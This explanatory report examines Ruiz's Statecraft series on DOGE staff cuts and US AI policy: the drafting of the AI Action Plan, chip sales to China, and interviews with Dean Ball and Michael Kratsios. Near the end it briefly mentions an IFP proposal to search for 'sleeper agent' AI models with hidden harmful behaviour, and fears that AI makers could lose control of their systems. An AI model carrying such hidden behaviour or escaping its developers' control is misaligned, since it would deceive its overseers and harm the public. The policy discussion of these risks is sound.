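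From the right, The Dispatch published an argument that DOGE was correct to focus on the federal workforce, because 2.3 million civilian employees would receive an estimated $403 billion in pay and benefits in 2025. That December, Trump's personnel chief also defended DOGE to Ruiz in Statecraft's *99.8% of Federal Employees Get Good Performance Reviews*, saying the government had to provide good services without running deficits of more than $2 trillion a year. Neither argument quite contradicts Ruiz. Headcount matters if the aim is to spend less, and he allows that staff cuts may be worthwhile for reasons other than speed. He claims that cuts won't make the remaining employees work any faster.

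DOGE closed in November 2025, and the next month Musk called it only "somewhat successful" and said he wouldn't do it again, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk admits DOGE was only somewhat successful* (2025). In July 2026 the *Washington Post* counted nearly two dozen DOGE hires still in government, as quoted in beSpacific's *DOGE was supposed to be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026). The modernization Ruiz had hoped for also looks doubtful. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* concludes that DOGE did little about outdated rules or recruitment and may have made it harder for agencies to adopt AI.

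Ruiz's view has a precedent in the 1990s. John Kamensky, who worked on Vice President Al Gore's effort to streamline government, told him on Statecraft that the reformers had hoped to simplify hiring and purchasing rules so that agencies could manage with fewer people. Instead, "Congress ate dessert first" and cut the people without simplifying the rules. Much of the work moved to contractors, whom Ruiz called a "dark matter version of the federal workforce". The Jackpot's *What DOGE Didn't Do* quotes the exchange and argues that DOGE made the same mistake.

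Both cases support Ruiz's claim that cutting staff alone doesn't work. They are weaker evidence for his claim that officials would do better with fewer rules, because the reformers didn't cut the rules first in either case. Ruiz's own coverage of USAID in Afghanistan suggests that cutting rules could be risky, since inspectors general repeatedly found that the agency couldn't track where its money went and had resisted oversight by Congress. An agency like that might work faster with fewer rules, but someone would still have to check how it spent the money.

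## How did Statecraft come to cover AI policy, and what has Ruiz said about AI?

Statecraft began covering AI late, and for much the same reason it covered foreign aid and federal hiring, which was that someone in government had to write a policy and then persuade agencies to carry it out. By September 2025 the series had expanded well beyond exit interviews to include economists, political scientists and serving officials, but Ruiz told readers that its core value still lay in interviewing officials as they left government and "making them reveal their secrets."

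AI has taken up a small share of the series. No title on Statecraft's 2024 list of posts mentions it. One title on the 2025 list, "How to Write the AI Action Plan", does, and the fall 2025 roundup contains a second interview largely about AI. Those are two posts out of 97, or about 2 percent. Titles understate the coverage a little, since Statecraft also ran interviews about federal subsidies for chip factories, and AI systems need advanced chips.

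AI's share of Statecraft's coverage did not obviously grow in 2026. A January episode dealt partly with chip exports to China, but no title on Statecraft's list from December to mid-March mentions AI. Two podcast episodes followed in June, one on presidential power and one on how federal agencies fire people, according to Statecraft's feed.

In the notes to Statecraft in March 2026, Ruiz grouped the AI Action Plan interview with two others about "big strategic documents published by the executive branch." The other two covered the Biden administration's Africa strategy and the 2017 National Security Strategy. He seems to have been at least as interested in how officials write these documents as in their subjects.

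### Kratsios before the White House

Ruiz had discussed AI policy with Michael Kratsios, a future official, a year before the Action Plan interview. In September 2024 he moderated a panel in San Francisco on defense manufacturing with Kratsios and Trae Stephens, a co-founder of the defense technology company Anduril. Kratsios had been chief technology officer of the United States in Trump's first term, and by the time of the panel he was at Scale AI.

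In Statecraft's *How to Rebuild the Arsenal of Democracy*, Kratsios divided technology policy into "protect" actions, such as restricting chip exports, and "promote" actions, such as helping American companies sell abroad. He had learned the value of promotion in the first Trump administration, when he asked allies to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their telecom networks but had no American product to offer instead. In AI, he said, the United States had the best chips and the best models. He wanted to help other countries buy them with money from the Export-Import Bank, the Development Finance Corporation and even USAID.

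He was less confident about protection. He thought restricting advanced chips made sense if China needed them for military AI, but he called enforcement "a leaky process". He cited a report that iFlytek, a Chinese voice recognition company, had trained models on restricted Nvidia chips by renting time on them from an American cloud provider.

The panel foreshadowed later policy. The administration Kratsios joined dismantled USAID, but in July 2025 Trump signed an order to promote exports of American AI.

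### Writing the AI Action Plan

Ruiz's longest interview about AI was with Dean Ball, who had just left OSTP, the White House science office. The two had played on the same trivia team. Ruiz told readers that Ball thought more clearly about the near future than most people, but that he didn't agree with Ball on everything.

The AI Action Plan, which Ball drafted, came out in July 2025 and replaced President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump had revoked in his first week. According to Ball, most government AI strategies only state that the technology has benefits and risks. He wanted specific steps that agencies could take with their existing budgets and legal powers. The plan has three pillars, each with roughly a dozen objectives. Each objective has a paragraph of explanation and a few recommended actions, more than 90 actions in all.

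A White House document like this normally goes through the interagency process, the rounds of comment and approval in which any affected agency can ask for changes. Ball used that process for the executive orders that accompanied the plan. But the plan only made recommendations, so he had more freedom to decide how agencies would approve it.

Ball sent each agency only the objectives that concerned it. If only one of five actions under an objective named an agency, the agency still received all five for context. The Commerce Department appeared so often that it received nearly the whole plan. Ball compared the result to 20 or perhaps 40 interagency processes running at once. White House offices saw the full text about a month before publication. Agencies saw it at the very end, but Ball asked them to approve only their own parts.

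He said he didn't send the full draft to everyone mainly because doing so would have made a leak more likely and invited comments from career staff on matters outside their responsibility. He also used AI to simulate agencies' objections before he heard the real ones.

About three-quarters of the final plan was in place by late April. Ball spent the next two and a half months negotiating wording and winning over agency leaders. When agencies wanted incompatible changes, he could choose between them because he controlled the draft. He said no agency's leaders were surprised by what the plan required of them.

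An agency can't object to a conflict with another agency's section if it hasn't seen that section, an obvious drawback of the method that Ruiz didn't raise. Ball himself had complained that career officials would give him two hours to approve a document while withholding "a mountain of context". His own process gave agencies much more time, and he visited many of them in person, but it also worked by limiting what they saw.

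An earlier formal request for public comments drew just over 10,000 replies. Ball found a small number of them extremely useful, especially on power for data centers. Dairy farmers' groups also wrote in. Ball had wanted a section on agriculture but dropped it because he didn't have enough ideas he felt sure of.

### How a small office gained influence

OSTP controls no budget, and it had only 25 or 30 people when Ball left. Former staff told him it had about 150 under Biden. Ball expected to need a promotion to get anything done, but found that nobody cared about titles below the most senior rank. People invited him to meetings if they thought he would be useful. That mattered because the White House chief of staff, as Ball put it, could look only about ten days ahead and needed answers immediately.

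Luck also helped. In late May 2025 Marco Rubio reorganized the National Security Council, which in most administrations leads on technology and overshadows OSTP. Much of its technology work moved to OSTP, and anything related to AI went to Ball. He thought the change strengthened OSTP within the White House but may have weakened it in dealing with the departments, because a cabinet secretary can resist OSTP alone more easily than OSTP and the National Security Council together.

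Ball argued that his smaller office had done considerably more than Biden's. He said extra staff can get in each other's way, and that separate teams for biotechnology and biosecurity, for example, might spend their time fighting over who handled which issues. The example is plausible, but Ball was comparing his own office with its predecessor, and he offered no measure of what either had achieved.

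### Who makes the agencies act?

Ruiz challenged Ball most on what would happen after publication. Ball had praised the administration's clear lines of command, with the president relying on cabinet secretaries instead of a large White House staff. Ruiz replied that decisions could pile up at the top. He cited reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was personally approving every contract worth more than $100,000. More than 200 contracts at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, part of his department, were waiting for him, including some for office supplies.

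Ball answered that Trump was not a micromanager. Ruiz accepted that but said huge organizations several levels down were stuck behind a single political appointee. Ball then conceded that some secretaries do micromanage, and said their deputies copy them so that staff can't go over their heads.

Ruiz then asked who would make sure that the intelligence agencies followed one of the hardest recommendations, which was to monitor the capabilities of China's leading AI labs. Ball said that it wouldn't have been him, because although he understood the technology, the job needed someone the agencies already trusted. If an agency still resisted, OSTP could ask the White House chief of staff to intervene.

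Ruiz objected that a cabinet secretary can't personally chase progress reports every two weeks, so the work needs "a whole stack of people". Ball agreed that OSTP would have to hire, and that turf wars would follow. This weakens Ball's case for a small office, because twenty-five people may be enough to write a plan quickly but too few to follow up on 90 recommendations.

Data center security seemed to suit Ball's skills better, and Ruiz asked whether he could have led that work from inside. The plan calls for secure data centers for defense and intelligence work. Ball had heard that some private ones might be safer than the government's classified facilities, because official standards are out of date and meeting them becomes a formality. He agreed that someone at the White House could push for better standards. But the details still needed working out, and he had concluded that the White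 House was a bad place to develop ideas, so people had to arrive with them "fully baked."

That was part of why Ball left. He also worried that if he stayed, he would settle into his power, as officials tend to do, and in two years might ignore a newcomer with a good idea because he saw a competitor. Ruiz declined to say whether Ball should have stayed. He said the Biden administration had been proud of keeping its senior people, while many Trump appointees planned to do one job and leave, and that each approach could fail in its own way.

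### The argument over federal land

Part of the conversation was about building AI data centers on federal land, which Ruiz's employer, IFP, had argued for. Tim Fist, IFP's emerging technology director, wanted developers to accept conditions such as cybersecurity guarantees in return. Ball saw the appeal but distrusted the arrangement because a future administration could write whatever it liked into a lease. He also didn't think a lack of land was holding back construction, and he was glad that the Trump administration had made federal land a smaller priority.

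Ruiz wrote in a note added to the transcript that his colleagues agreed that private land was plentiful. He said they valued federal land because a single authority could handle permits and approvals there and use national security powers to speed up construction. According to a second note, the Department of Energy had just asked for proposals to build AI data centers at the Idaho National Laboratory, and bidders had to include a security plan.

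The first note is a reply to Ball's point about scarcity, and the second describes the government attaching a condition of the kind Fist wanted. Neither covers Ball's main fear, about the conditions a later administration might add. Ruiz said whose argument he was giving, but he gave it in the edited text, where Ball could not reply.

### Selling chips to China

The chip dispute comes up in several episodes. When Ruiz interviewed Ball, the administration had recently lifted its ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia was preparing a more powerful one, the B30A. Ball thought there was a reasonable case for selling some chips, so that China would depend on American suppliers instead of building its own industry. But the government would have to decide how many to allow, and how much better they could be than China's best chips. Factory capacity in Taiwan limits the supply of advanced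 chips, so each one sold to China is one fewer for American companies.

Ruiz asked whether American companies should therefore get the first chance to buy them. Ball liked the idea but suspected lawyers would find a way around it. Ruiz then asked how any limit could hold if buyers in Malaysia passed chips on to China. Ball pointed out that the Action Plan calls for the government to enforce export rules but takes no position on what those rules should be. The plan also suggests exploring ways to verify where chips are, an idea similar to the IFP proposal that Ruiz had named as a favorite in the techno-industrial playbook.

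The subject came up again on January 14, 2026, when Ruiz recorded an episode with three liberal experts on Trump's economic policy: Daleep Singh and Peter Harrell, who both worked in the Biden White House, and Arnab Datta, Ruiz's colleague at IFP. The day before, the Trump administration had issued a rule letting Nvidia sell high-end AI chips to China.

In Statecraft's transcript, Singh called the decision "a seismic error." The rule covered the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20, though the administration still held back Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation. Singh rejected the theory that sales would keep China dependent on Nvidia. He said Beijing had ordered state-owned companies in 2022 to get rid of American chips by 2027, and that China would use the H200 only until Huawei could make something comparable, perhaps in late 2027. If he is right, the case that Ball found reasonable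 fails, because China would buy the chips and build its own industry anyway.

Singh also complained that the United States had received little for the chips beyond some soybean purchases, renewed supplies of rare earths and a presidential trip to Beijing. Ruiz objected that rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, were "a pretty big deal". Singh agreed but said the two countries were now trading one restriction for another and that China believed it could stand more pain. None of the three guests defended the H200 decision.

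### Kratsios in office

Ruiz interviewed Kratsios again on October 18, 2025, when Kratsios was director of OSTP. They spoke at the Progress Conference in Berkeley, which Kratsios joined by video because of the government shutdown. Kratsios was limited in what he could discuss, so Ruiz mostly asked about the administration's stated AI and science policy.

Ruiz's best question in Statecraft's interview was whether the administration's aims were in tension. It wanted the world to run on American AI, but it also opposed global governance of AI and said each country should choose its own path.

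Kratsios said they weren't, and returned to the story of Huawei. China couldn't yet make enough chips to export them, he said, so for a year or two the United States could be the only country selling a full package of chips, models and applications. He later admitted he hadn't quite answered the question and tried again, saying that governments don't want their sensitive data going to a foreign country, even the United States, so American companies could design systems that meet each country's standards.

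That addresses a worry about data. But a country that keeps its data at home could still depend on American companies for its chips and models, and the export program is meant to create that dependence.

Kratsios said recruiting technical staff was one of the things he most wished the government did better. Candidates for his office, he said, had to give up any technology-related shares, which many had spent years accumulating.

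Ruiz ended by asking about AI risk. He said the hosts at Lighthaven, the conference venue, tended to be more worried about AI than Kratsios was, and asked what Kratsios would say to them. Kratsios replied that no administration had been more committed to bringing the benefits of technology to Americans. He said the United States was in a race and couldn't assume that the rest of the world would "play along" with limits it set for itself. He added that American companies thought carefully about how they developed AI, and that there would be "a lot of perils" if other countries didn't use their products.

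Kratsios was describing the danger of losing to China. People who worry about advanced AI often fear that its makers, in any country, could lose control of it. He didn't address that danger, and the interview ended there.

Ball had been more willing to discuss it. Before joining the government, he had argued that a Trump administration might take AI safety more seriously than a Democratic one, and Ruiz asked him how that argument looked a year later. Ball said he felt "great" about it. He argued that Republicans respond to big questions, such as whether humans will stay in control, while Democrats first need to know how a risk affects each group in their coalition. Ruiz moved on without questioning the claim.

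### IFP's positions

IFP takes positions that Ruiz's guests don't always share. In August 2025, it published proposals to protect American AI from theft by foreign governments and to have the military lead a search for "sleeper agents", AI models with hidden harmful behavior that appears only under certain conditions.

A year later, IFP turned to the prospect of AI doing more and more of the research that improves AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) made 23 recommendations in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* The paper opens with an appeal from July 2026, in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to build the capacity to "pace" such research.

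*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary for readers of Noah Smith's Noahpinion, lists state capacity among the report's main areas, meaning the government's ability to understand and respond to automated research. It also calls for technology that would let countries that distrust each other verify an AI agreement, and for more transparency. It supports extending the American lead over China, partly to allow more time to manage the risks.

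In its full list of recommendations, the Institute for Progress asks Congress to ensure that the United States has enough electricity and can build data centers. It also asks the government to work with China on guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability. Competition and cooperation could conflict, since China may be less willing to cooperate with a country trying to widen its lead, but the institute expects the lead to give the United States more leverage.

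In October 2026 the Institute for Progress published *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, which argues that the government could double the lead by the end of 2027 using powers it already has. Ball's approach to the Action Plan also relied on existing powers.

Ruiz is not among the seven authors of the August report, and a think tank's publications are weak evidence of what its editor thinks.

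### Ruiz in his own voice

Most of what Ruiz himself has said about AI in Statecraft concerns China. In a note to the Ball interview he wrote, "At IFP, we think exporting the H20 to China carries significant risk." He was giving the institute's view, though he included himself in the "we". He wrote more personally in his March 2025 essay, where he regretted DOGE's cuts to export control staff.

In the January episode, a speaker who was probably Ruiz says that the planned H200 sales looked too small to do much damage to the American advantage in computing power, and that this was "probably a win" compared with selling Blackwell chips in large numbers. The transcript doesn't name the speaker, but Ruiz's lines usually appear that way. If it was him, he was less worried about the decision than Singh and the IFP colleagues whose reports had warned that such sales could eliminate the advantage.

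Ruiz doesn't say in either of the two 2025 interviews how dangerous he thinks advanced AI could become, whether its makers can keep it under control, or how strictly the government should regulate them. His questions don't reveal his views either. He raised safety with Ball by citing Ball's own argument, and with Kratsios on behalf of the conference hosts.

He did mention the debate in his notes on that conference, but only to say he wished the year's program had included "a battle royale" between the economist Tyler Cowen and the Lighthaven rationalists over whether economists can model AI doom. He didn't say which side he would have backed.
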